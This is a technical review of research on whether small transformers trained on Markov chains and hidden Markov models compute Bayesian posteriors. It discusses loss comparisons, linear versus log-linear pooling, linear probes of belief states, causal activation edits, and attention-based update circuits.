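| Uniform base | 4 | 0.037 / 0.041 | 0.00003–0.028 |
| Shared base | 8 | 0.0066 / 0.0052 | 0.001–0.004 |

Two layers were not enough to handle the hidden encoding. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token compared with a predictor given the true parameters. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and treated the 16 tokens as a single chain lost 0.124. The eight-layer networks lost 0.040, close to the 0.038 lost by the informed Bayesian predictor.

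They also had four times as much training, but training alone does not explain the difference. Training a two-layer network on four times as many sequences lowered its gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, whereas doubling the training of an eight-layer network, which was still improving, cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The two-layer network seems to lack the capacity to close its gap.

Even the eight-layer networks had gaps about ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the mixture is hardest to imitate after 256 tokens because the posterior over encodings is neither flat nor concentrated. Averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms would also be most likely to give different answers at that point.

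In another experiment, the network also had to infer which family each sequence came from. The known-encoding product, uniform-base and shared-base sources each had probability 1/3. Informed Bayes averages the three families' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After four tokens, the gaps were 0.0197 and 0.0190 bits for the two runs with two layers. With four layers and the same training sequences, the gaps fell to 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits.

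By then the data had barely begun to identify the family. Uncertainty about the family had added a total of 0.176 bits to informed Bayes's loss, out of a possible 1.58. The networks therefore came close to the mixture while all three families were still plausible.

### Predictions beyond the learning curve

A network could match the average loss without using the shared structure as informed Bayes does. Feder and Urbanke therefore derived four specific predictions from the family and the prior, then tested trained networks on them.

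In one test, the current token had not appeared before, so there was no direct evidence about what follows it. In the shared-base source, the other rows still provide evidence about which tokens are more likely in the sequence. With this evidence, informed Bayes beat a uniform guess by 0.799 bits and the transformer beat it by 0.793, at depth 1 after 64 tokens. A simple count of tokens does nearly as well at low depth, but at depth 8 it was 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. In the uniform-base source, where the other rows provide no such evidence, the transformer correctly predicted an almost uniform distribution.

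Another test concerned copying, in which a network raises the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on normal sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn frequencies but not order. At depth 0, the order carries no information, and looking for patterns in it made both the network and the Bayesian predictor less accurate. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using the order improved the network's predictions by 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262 bits.

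The remaining tests used sequences from outside the training distribution, where low training loss no longer implies that a network's predictions match the Bayesian mixture's. In a simple example from the note *A Research Question*, one symbol appears either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time in every training sequence, so training does little to determine what a network should predict when the symbol's true share is 1/2.

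Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled the tokens of the known-encoding source, so that the two values no longer followed separate chains. Informed Bayes can fit only a pair of separate chains, and in theory its extra loss approaches 2.237 bits per token as the sequence grows, for sources of depth 4. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for informed Bayes and 2.309 for the two-layer transformer, which thus predicted as if the values still followed separate chains. The transformer did worse than informed Bayes at intermediate lengths. After 32 tokens the gap was 0.209 bits, compared with 0.062 for four-layer networks.

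In the last test, one or both values switched to a new chain after 256 tokens. Informed Bayes should lose exactly twice as much extra from two changes as from one. At depth 4 after 1,024 tokens, doubling the network's extra loss from one change gives 0.345 bits, and its measured loss from two was 0.350. This is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction than it may seem, because any predictor that treats the two values separately and symmetrically shows the same doubling. (On some coins outside the training prior, the networks departed clearly from informed Bayes.)

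### Can these results tell the pools apart?

Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." In some of these experiments, such agreement does not even show that the output is a linear pool.

For the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the two pools give nearly the same prediction even after a single 1, and they converge as evidence accumulates. Using the log-linear pool would add only about 0.0025 bits to the total loss over 256 predictions. The measured gap was 0.0017 bits with a standard error of 0.0013, which is consistent with either rule.

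Measuring the divergence directly is more precise but still inconclusive. The divergence averaged 9.5 millionths of a bit per prediction, or 0.0024 bits over the sequence, which is almost exactly what a log-linear pool would produce. This match is probably a coincidence, because the network trained on coins of any bias had a similar total of 0.0031 bits, and log-linear pooling would have produced a much larger divergence for that network.

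If a coin's bias θ has a uniform prior, its posterior density after a single 1 is 2θ. The linear pool then predicts another 1 with probability 2/3. The posterior average of log θ is −1/2 and that of log(1 − θ) is −3/2, so the log-linear pool has log-odds of 1 and predicts another 1 with probability 0.731. Its expected log loss is therefore higher than the linear pool's, by 0.0145 bits on this prediction and by about 0.028 bits in total over the first two predictions that Feder and Urbanke scored. The measured gap over all 256 predictions was −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014, so the network was not using a log-linear pool weighted by the posterior over biases.

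Regression is an even clearer case if the network outputs a distribution. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer to predict a mean and a variance. The prompt contained 20 datasets that revealed the prior, then examples from the task itself. On linear regression with priors like those in training, the output diverged negligibly from the exact posterior predictive distribution at every number of examples.

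The two pools have the same mean here but different variances. The linear pool's variance is the noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the regression weights. The log-linear pool averages log-probabilities, which removes the second term. With five examples and eight unknown weights, the data leave at least three directions of the weight space undetermined, each with a prior variance of 1. The noise variance is 0.25, so the correct variance is typically at least 3.25, while the log-linear pool's is 0.25. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 4.7 nats in one direction and 0.8 in the other, so the difference would be easy to detect. But this network has no softmax over tokens, so the result shows only that a transformer's layers can supply the uncertainty that a log-linear pool leaves out.

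The remaining experiments are less useful for distinguishing linear from log-linear pooling. In the regression task of Panwar and colleagues, the two families predict bell curves of equal width for any prompt. Linear and log-linear pools of such curves have the same mean, and the network outputs only a mean.

The families Wakayama and Suzuki used have different variances, so the mixture and the log-linear pool would have different means. Suppose the linear family predicts 3 with variance 5, the tanh family predicts −3 with variance 2, and both are equally likely. (These variances are typical of the two families before the first example.) The mixture's mean is 0. The log-linear pool's mean is −1.29, because it also weights each family by the inverse of its variance. The errors after one or two examples could therefore distinguish the two pools, but the study compares the network only with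 the mixture and the oracle.

In the test with three families of Markov chains, the families are still equally likely after one token, but they disagree on the probability that the token repeats. The shared-base family gives 6.5 percent, while the other two give 1/64, or 1.6 percent. A linear pool, which is the Bayesian mixture, gives 3.2 percent. A log-linear pool gives 2.5 percent, which raises the expected loss by 0.0012 bits. The two four-layer networks had gaps from the Bayesian mixture of 0.0080 and 0.0067 bits at this point, several times too large for the test to show which pool they use.

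Longer sequences may not help distinguish one pool from another, even when the posterior stays divided. Feder and Urbanke prove that it may be impossible to tell, even with unlimited data, whether a sequence came from the uniform-base or the shared-base family, because both can produce the same chain. But once the predictors for both families have learned that chain, they make the same predictions, so the choice of pool no longer affects the result.

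No published study appears to have directly compared arithmetic and geometric averages of predictors as descriptions of the same trained transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues could have done so, since they model a network's output as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. They used an arithmetic average and fitted it to networks trained on urn, linear regression and classification tasks. A geometric average of the same two predictors would be the obvious alternative to test.

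In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), transformers trained on Markov chains approached the Bayes-optimal predictor on tasks where that predictor adds a constant to every count. On tasks where shorter contexts also carried structured evidence, the transformers beat baselines that add a fixed constant.

A direct test would be feasible with small networks if the hypotheses disagreed as strongly as A and B in the earlier example. Log-linear pooling adds 0.35 bits of loss on a single prediction there, fourteen times the largest gap for the eight-layer networks on the hidden encoding. The test would also have to fix the pooling weights in advance, because with only two possible outcomes, a log-linear pool of biases 0.2 and 0.8 can produce any probability between them if its weights can differ from the posterior.

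Even a clear result would concern only the network's output. For a coin of any bias, the mixture's probability of a 1 is the number of 1s plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. A network can compute this from the counts alone, as with the two-bias coin.

The network cannot keep a separate weight for each of the 259 million possible hidden encodings, because the eight-layer version has only 512 numbers in its residual stream at each position. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the network instead compares which tokens tend to follow each label and gradually works out which labels share a value. This would be a compressed form of the posterior, or a substitute that gives nearly the same predictions.

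## Does the residual stream contain the posterior?

To find out whether a network holds a posterior or reaches the same predictions by a shortcut, researchers train small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. They compute the exact belief state after every token and check whether a linear probe can recover it from the residual stream. The probe usually recovers it almost exactly. Evidence that the network also uses the recovered belief state is newer and more limited.

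### How a belief state changes with each token

Write the belief state as a row vector η with one probability per hidden state. Each token x has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. When x appears, the belief state becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand.

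The main experiment of Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Each entry of the matrix for A is the probability of a move times the probability that the new state emits A:

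$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \times 0.85 & 0.05 \times 0.075 & 0.05 \times 0.075 \\ 0.05 \times 0.85 & 0.9 \times 0.075 & 0.05 \times 0.075 \\ 0.05 \times 0.85 & 0.05 \times 0.075 & 0.9 \times 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer with no information starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, multiplying by the matrix gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing these numbers by their sum, 1/3, gives the new belief state, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the belief state becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The newer token has more influence on the belief state, but the earlier A still affects it.

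The observer predicts the next token by averaging the next-token probabilities of the hidden states, weighted by the belief state. This is a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are the hidden states. The next token is A with probability 0.7725 from the first state and 0.11375 from either of the others. After a single A, the belief state gives the first state a weight of 0.85, so the probability of another A is 0.85 × 0.7725 + 0.15 × 0.11375 = 0.674.

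### Tasks as hidden states that never change

The same formula covers a posterior over tasks if we treat the task as a hidden state that never changes. For the coin with a bias of 0.8 or 0.2, the matrix for a 1 has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Observing a single 1 changes the prior (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the same result Bayes' rule gave before.

Shai and colleagues apply this idea to the users of a language model. Each user is a separate part of the process, and the network has to infer from the context both who is writing and what state that person is in. The belief state has one entry for every combination of user and state, and the entries for one user sum to that user's posterior probability. Since addition is linear, a linear probe that recovers the whole belief state recovers this posterior too.

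The two kinds of posterior differ in how long evidence stays relevant. In Mess3, the hidden state keeps changing, so old evidence becomes less relevant. Without new tokens, the belief state would come 15 percent closer to uniform at every step. A network can therefore approximate the belief state from the last few tokens. When the task is fixed, early evidence matters as much as recent evidence, so the network has to accumulate it over the whole context. The experiments below do not test whether a network can do this, because they use processes whose hidden states keep changing, mostly with contexts of ten tokens or fewer.

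### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3. Its residual stream has 64 numbers at each position. The possible beliefs about Mess3's three hidden states form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. Because this happens again with every token, the belief states that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

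The researchers recorded the activations after the last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 activation values. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

They ran three controls:

- At earlier checkpoints in training, the pattern was less distinct, and the regression error fell as the network's loss fell.
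- When they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80 percent.
- When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the regression put every input near the centre of the triangle. Regression therefore cannot produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

These controls rule out a statistical artefact, but Mess3 has a limitation that they do not address. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.11375 plus 0.65875 times the belief in the first state, and the same holds for the other tokens and states. Anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can therefore work out the belief state. Any network that predicts well must have this information after its last layer, whether or not it represents hidden states as such. (The readout needs log-probabilities, so it is still notable that a linear probe recovers probabilities. A later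 section takes up which of the two the network stores.)

### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

The Random-Random-XOR process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point can pass through 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. For example, an observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both assign equal probability to 0 and 1, and their predictions differ only for later tokens.

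Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network keeps distinctions that it does not need to predict the next token. This result is better evidence that the network represents belief states than the Mess3 fractal is.

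However, the whole geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. They had expected the last layer to lose some of it, since the readout needs only the distinctions that affect the next token. Earlier layers can still pass the other distinctions to later positions through attention.

Joining the layers also gives the regression more freedom to fit noise. The process allows only about a thousand contexts of up to ten tokens, and four layers supply 256 numbers for each, so a regression would explain about a quarter of the variance even in random labels. That is too little to account for the match, and the regression error again fell as the network's predictions improved.

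Training tends to produce this linear geometry, but a network can predict well without it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They also note that they did not test whether their trained network performs Bayesian updates. The next section covers how its layers might do so.

### Splitting the posterior into factors

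A full belief state quickly becomes too large to store as the number of processes grows. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, and a posterior over them has 242 free numbers. But if the processes stay independent given the tokens so far, the joint posterior is the product of five separate posteriors with two free numbers each, or ten in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which version networks learn. Three of their five processes were versions of Mess3. The other two have no finite set of hidden states, but two numbers are enough to track each one. Each of the 432 possible combinations of the five outputs had its own token, so nothing in a token showed that it combined five outputs.

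After training, 11 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint posterior would have needed 135. The residual stream had 120 dimensions, so the network could have used more than 11. The result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, enough to hold the entire joint posterior. Each process also had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This separation was already visible in the token embeddings, which had about 12 significant dimensions, the number needed to encode the five outputs separately.

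The posterior can factor without loss even when the processes are not fully independent. In another experiment, each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. These outputs can be read from the tokens, so the posterior still factored, and the network again used about ten dimensions.

Factored beliefs suit an additive readout, as with Feder and Urbanke's product source, but the prediction for each process is still a mixture over that process's states.

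Noise makes it impossible to factor the posterior exactly. Suppose two processes have two equally likely states each, and each token combines one output from each process. Each output matches its state 90 percent of the time, but half of all tokens are random. After one token, the probability is 53 percent that both states match it, 13 percent that neither does, and 17 percent for each of the other two cases. Each state on its own matches with probability 70 percent. A network that stored only these two marginal probabilities would have to multiply them, which gives 49 percent for both and 9 percent for neither. The product is wrong because a token that is misleading about one process is probably noise, and therefore uninformative about the other.

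In the experiments with noise, networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. At low noise levels, they stayed at about ten dimensions. At higher levels, they slowly added dimensions, which let them represent the correlations between processes. So a network may learn an approximate posterior when the exact one needs many more dimensions and improves its predictions only slightly.

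This study used regressions and dimension counts and did not edit activations. A count based on variance can also miss information in directions where activations vary very little.

### Beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to two agents, each with a hidden state, whose outputs become each other's next inputs. The researchers proved that if the agents' states are independent at the start, an observer who sees both outputs can track the two agents separately without losing information. They trained four-layer transformers on such loops. For a loop between a version of Mess3 and a two-state process, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

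The difference in size between the joint posterior and the separate posteriors grows with the number of agents. In a ring of three agents that pass messages along, the joint posterior has 728 free parameters and the separate posteriors have 24. In rings of three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to hold 95 percent of the variance was within one of what the separate posteriors would need. With five agents, the joint posterior would have needed 124 dimensions.

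If the network sees only one agent's outputs, the posterior no longer factors, because the observer has to guess what the other agent did. For one family of processes, hiding an agent increased the dimensions needed for the exact belief state from 8 to about 22. The trained networks' representations grew from 16 dimensions on average to 27 or 28. Bayesian inference requires such an increase even though the network has less information, and the increase would be hard to explain if the network tracked only statistics of the visible tokens.

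### What an untrained network already contains

High probe accuracy is weak evidence on its own. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network was trained and at least 0.998 after.

The latest token explains much of the early success. In Mess3, the average belief after an A, over all possible histories, is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the latest token alone accounts for at least 60 percent of the variance in each belief probability. Even a network with random weights carries that token's embedding in the residual stream, and its attention heads add an imprecise record of earlier tokens. A linear probe can estimate the belief state fairly well from this information.

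The effect of training therefore appears in the unexplained variance, which fell by a factor of 40 to 280 across the two versions of the loop. Probes for shuffled beliefs explained almost none of the variance throughout.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, found no such improvement. That study trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Probes on the trained networks had an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but probes on untrained networks did about as well, and so did probes that saw only the last four tokens. The table gives the average KL divergence from the true belief state, for which lower is better:

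| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The difference between the two studies may come from the amount of training. Training of the two-layer networks stopped once their loss was within 0.02 nats of the optimum, while the networks of Ehrlich and colleagues came within about 0.005. When beliefs depend mostly on recent tokens, there is little left to improve in the last 0.02 nats. Either way, without an untrained network for comparison, an R² of 0.9 is very weak evidence of what training has produced.

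### Information that the network uses

Even a probe that beats every control shows only that the residual stream contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the represented belief and see whether the output changes as Bayes' rule requires. The two studies by Shai's group did not run this test.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on the original Mess3 network. They compared three ways of finding the directions that represent the belief state. One was ordinary regression, as in the 2024 study. Another was ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The last, distributed alignment search, ignores decoding and looks for directions along which edits have the desired effect on the output. The errors are mean squared errors:

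| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the belief state best, but edits along the directions it found barely changed the output. The plane it found was almost perpendicular (89.8 degrees) to the one found by alignment search.

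Along each principal direction of the activations, ordinary regression assigns a weight equal to the covariance with the belief divided by the variance of the activations. Where the variance is tiny, even a slight covariance produces a huge weight. Ridge regression keeps such weights small by adding a constant to the denominator. The variance along the ordinary probe's directions was hundreds of millions of times smaller than along the ridge probe's.

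The 2024 fractal came from ordinary regression, so it does not show which directions the network uses. But the ridge result supports the main claim, since edits to the belief along the directions found by ridge regression changed the output almost exactly as they should. The decoding error in those directions is about 40 times larger, so the belief that the readout uses is less perfectly linear than the original picture suggested.

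Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the same problem by reversing the regression to predict activations from beliefs. To edit the belief about one agent, they replaced it with the belief from another sequence and added the corresponding change to the residual stream. They then compared the output with the exact Bayesian prediction for the edited belief. In the loops between Mess3 and the two-state process, the edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original output and the Bayesian prediction.

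The method failed for loops containing another two-state process, the simple nonunifilar source. The edits closed between 69 and 90 percent of the gap in three cases, but in the fourth they moved the output 41 percent further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why. A failed edit doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the belief, because the edit itself may produce unnatural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) showed this for days of the week in a language model. Moving the activations in a straight line from one day to another made the predictions jump between days that are not adjacent, while moving them along the curve of natural activations took the predictions through the days in order.

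Partial edits also worked. When Ehrlich and colleagues moved a belief halfway to its new value, the output was 16 to 56 times closer to the Bayesian prediction for the halfway belief than to the prediction for either end. This result is compatible with both linear and log-linear pooling. The Bayesian prediction for the halfway belief is the arithmetic average of the predictions for the two ends, which is a linear pool. But only the normalisation and the linear readout come after the edit, so a straight-line edit should change the logits along a nearly straight line, which amounts to log-linear pooling. That would also put the output close to the Bayesian prediction, because for the predictions of two Mess3 states, the log-linear pool at equal weights is about 35 times closer to the arithmetic average than to either prediction.

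*Markovian Circuit Tracing* also tested causation by swapping in activations from other sequences. Activations from a group associated with a different hidden state changed the output by 0.227 nats more than activations from the same group. This difference fell to 0.072 when the tokens revealed the state less clearly and to 0.002 when they barely revealed it. The networks that showed no benefit from training in the probe test thus still used information about the state, at least when the tokens made it easy to infer.

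In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), editing a large language model's belief changed its recommendation, except in the upper layers, where the belief could still be decoded but editing it no longer had this effect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also edits beliefs, and a later section covers its results.

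In their small networks, Emneby et al. and Ehrlich et al. made all their edits after the last layer. No attention head reads the residual stream there, so an edited belief can affect the current prediction but not the predictions at later positions. These edits show that the readout depends on the directions that represent the belief, but not that the network uses one belief state to compute the next. For Mess3, they also can't distinguish a belief from a prediction that the network has already made. Testing either would require editing the belief in an earlier layer and comparing the predictions several tokens later with those of an observer who held the edited belief.

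## How do attention and MLP layers compute the posterior?

In the best-understood case, attention adds one correction to the belief for each past token, and an MLP transforms the total nonlinearly into the posterior. Researchers have also specified weights for other circuits that approximate a posterior, which proves that a transformer can implement them, and some have found the same patterns in trained networks. Only a few studies test such mechanisms by removing heads or layers, and none described here edits an intermediate quantity, such as the weight on one hypothesis, and checks whether the prediction changes as Bayes' rule requires.

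### Sequential updates and parallel attention

For a hidden Markov model, Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, so the belief after the tenth token depends on the belief after the ninth. A transformer layer instead processes all positions at once, and each position can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. A network that applied one update per layer could therefore process only as many tokens as it has layers.

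The observer can rescale only at the end, so the belief before rescaling is the starting belief times a product of matrices, one per token. These matrices can be multiplied in any grouping, so multiplying neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on covers 64 tokens in six rounds. The order alone would therefore not be a problem, but each round multiplies quantities from different positions, whereas an attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors.

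In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3, the three-state process that Shai and colleagues used. They compared the residual stream after attention with the residual stream after the MLP. Both showed fractals, but only the fractal after the MLP matched the true belief states.

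### One correction per token

Let x be the probability that Mess3 moves to each of the other two states, so that it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x. If the belief in a state is 1/3 + δ and no new token is observed, the belief one step later is 1/3 + (1 − 3x)δ. The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix and determines how fast old evidence fades.

In the main example x is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55. Each state emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. A single A raises the belief in the first state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. One step later the same A is worth 0.147, and two steps later 0.081. According to Piotrowski and colleagues, the attention head adds up these corrections as if each token were the only one the observer had seen:

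$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} (1-3x)^{d-s}\,\big(P(\text{state} \mid z_s) - \pi\big).$$

Here π is the starting belief of 1/3 for each state, $z_s$ is the token at position s, and $P(\text{state} \mid z_s)$ is the belief based on that token alone.

The head's attention weight supplies the power of 1 − 3x in each term, and the vector that the head carries over from position s supplies the correction. In the trained network, the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and fell with distance at the predicted rate. The vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of the belief triangle.

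Attention weights have to sum to one, so they can't equal the powers of 0.55. The theory predicts that the network compensates with longer vectors at positions that receive less attention from the next position, and the trained network had them. The theory predicts the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

The table compares the sum of corrections with the exact posterior for the first state:

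| Tokens so far | Sum of corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| A long run of As | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overshoots because it gives every A the same effect. Under Bayes' rule, a token that confirms what the observer already believes changes the belief less.

When tokens are more informative, the sum may not be a valid probability distribution. In the version of Mess3 from the previous section, x is 0.05 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.85. After an A and then a B, the corrections add up to 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, and a probability can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that their formula closely matched the activations when the probability of a state's own token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the two increasingly differed outside that range.

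### Negative eigenvalues and a second head

If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, and the factor is −0.5. Evidence that the process was in the first state one step ago then makes that state less likely now, while the same evidence from two steps ago makes it slightly more likely.

One head cannot produce this alternation, because its attention weights are never negative and it carries over much the same vector for every occurrence of a token. In this range, networks with a single head represented the belief geometry incompletely and predicted worse. When Piotrowski and colleagues trained networks with two heads, one head covered the even distances and the other covered the odd ones, with vectors pointing in opposite directions. One layer with two heads was enough at every setting they tried.

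This is good evidence for the account because the theory predicted, from the eigenvalue alone, when a network would need another head. But the evidence comes from training different networks and reading their weights. The researchers did not intervene on a trained network, for example by reversing one head's vectors and checking the resulting beliefs.

### What the MLP has to do

Because the attention weights depend almost entirely on distance, everything computed before the MLP is close to a linear function of the tokens. The MLP therefore has to make each update depend on the current belief. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP as stretching some regions of the attention fractal and compressing others until the result matches the true belief states. They have no formula for this mapping.

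The sum does not always contain enough information for an exact answer. In the main example, the sequences BBBBBA and AABAAB give sums that differ by less than 0.003 in every entry, but the exact posterior for the first state is 0.43 after one and 0.39 after the other. The MLP may be able to separate them using the current token's embedding, which is also in the residual stream. For sequences that end in the same token, it would have to rely on finer differences in the sum.

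In this network, attention adds up the evidence in probability space, and the MLP then makes the result Bayesian. The MLP step is the least understood part, because the account of it rests on a comparison of the layer's input and output, while the account of attention is supported by the weights and activations.

### Attention weights as posterior probabilities

In the Mess3 network, attention weights depend on distance and don't encode which hypothesis is likely. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's three-layer construction, however, attention weights are probabilities of hypotheses. In their task, the lag between a token and the earlier one it depends on is drawn anew for each token, and the network has to estimate the lags' probabilities, λ.

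The posterior over λ has no closed form, even under a uniform prior. But the prediction is linear in λ, so a predictor needs only the posterior mean. It can then average the lags' predictions, using that mean as the weights.

Suppose there are two lags, and the fixed table of transition probabilities gives the current token a probability of 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.2 under lag 2. The first layer's attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. These are the lags' posterior probabilities for this one token, which statisticians call responsibilities.

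The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence. The third layer then estimates λ from these averages with one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method for weights that must stay positive and sum to one. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential of the gradient and then rescales the weights. If the weights start equal, the result is the softmax of a constant times the summed responsibilities, which an attention layer can compute directly.

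After the single token in the example, the exact posterior mean for lag 1 is 0.583, and one step of mirror descent with the step size from D'Angelo and Flammarion's theorem also gives 0.583. After ten tokens with the same probabilities, the exact mean is 0.875, but the same step size gives 0.966. Longer sequences need a smaller step, and the construction has only one adjustable constant to set it, which cannot suit every position. The researchers therefore trained each network only on the last prediction of sequences of a fixed length.

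The construction proves that the circuit is possible, and trained networks resemble it closely. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks on sequences of five symbols with three to five lags. The networks' predictions were about as far from the true probabilities as the construction's at every sequence length. Their attention maps had the same diagonal bands, and the first layer's attention matrix, after a softmax, resembled the true transition table. The study only observed the trained networks and did not edit the responsibilities or the estimate of λ.

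Five-layer networks did about as well as two steps of mirror descent, which come closer to the Bayesian answer in long sequences. Running mirror descent until it converges would be worse, because it would find the weights that make the data most likely rather than the posterior mean.

D'Angelo and Flammarion removed the final softmax and trained with squared error because the construction outputs averaged probabilities, not their logarithms. An MLP could have computed the logarithms, but they left it out to keep the weights readable. The experiment therefore shows that trained attention layers can compute a linear pool, but it doesn't test whether they do so when an additive logit readout follows.

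### Selecting one hypothesis

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), an earlier study with the same kind of first layer, kept the softmax. The lag is the same throughout a sequence, and the network must infer it. As the sequence grows, the Bayesian mixture gives nearly all its weight to one lag.

The study's three-layer construction scores each lag by its average responsibility instead of its likelihood, which can favor a different lag. Suppose lag 1 gives nine tokens probability 0.5 and a tenth token 0.0005, while lag 2 gives the nine 0.25 and the tenth 0.5. Lag 2 has the higher likelihood, with a posterior of 66 percent, because the tenth token is a thousand times more likely under lag 2. But the average responsibility is 0.60 for lag 1 and 0.40 for lag 2, because one token can lower an average over ten by at most 0.1. D'Angelo and colleagues state that their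 construction uses neither the likelihood nor the Bayesian average.

The trained networks put almost all their attention on the lag with the highest score, so they select one hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian predictor would average over hypotheses. The two methods agree on long sequences if the true lag has the highest average responsibility. The researchers proved this for simple cases and checked it numerically for others.

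In this circuit, the output matrix stores the logarithms of the transition table because a softmax follows it. Attention copies one past token, and the matrix maps it to the log-probabilities of the tokens that could follow it, which are the correct logits. If attention were split between two lags, the matrix would produce a weighted average of their log-probabilities, and the output would be a log-linear pool instead of the linear pool that a Bayesian mixture requires. Sharp attention avoids this error because the two pools are identical when one hypothesis has all the weight. This may be part of the reason training produces sharp attention, though the study did not test that.

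The evidence for selective induction heads is similar to that for the mirror-descent circuit. The construction proves that they are possible, and attention maps of trained networks show the same patterns as the construction.

Some networks do not select a single rule. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* compares the predictions of trained 12-layer networks with those of several other methods. The networks had to predict a number after seeing examples produced by one of 5 or 20 fixed linear rules, each with 20 inputs. In every setting with noise, their predictions were closer to the posterior mean than to those of any other method tested, including choosing the best-fitting rule. Nobody looked inside these networks, so the circuit described earlier, which a transformer provably can run, is only one candidate for what they do.

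### How training could produce responsibilities

To explain why gradient descent would make attention weights behave like probabilities of hypotheses, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives how cross-entropy training changes a single head. At each position, the loss determines a direction in which the head's output should move. If a past position's value vector points further in that direction than the attention-weighted average of the value vectors does, training raises that position's attention score. Training also moves each past position's value vector to reduce the errors of the positions that attend to it, in proportion to how strongly they attend.

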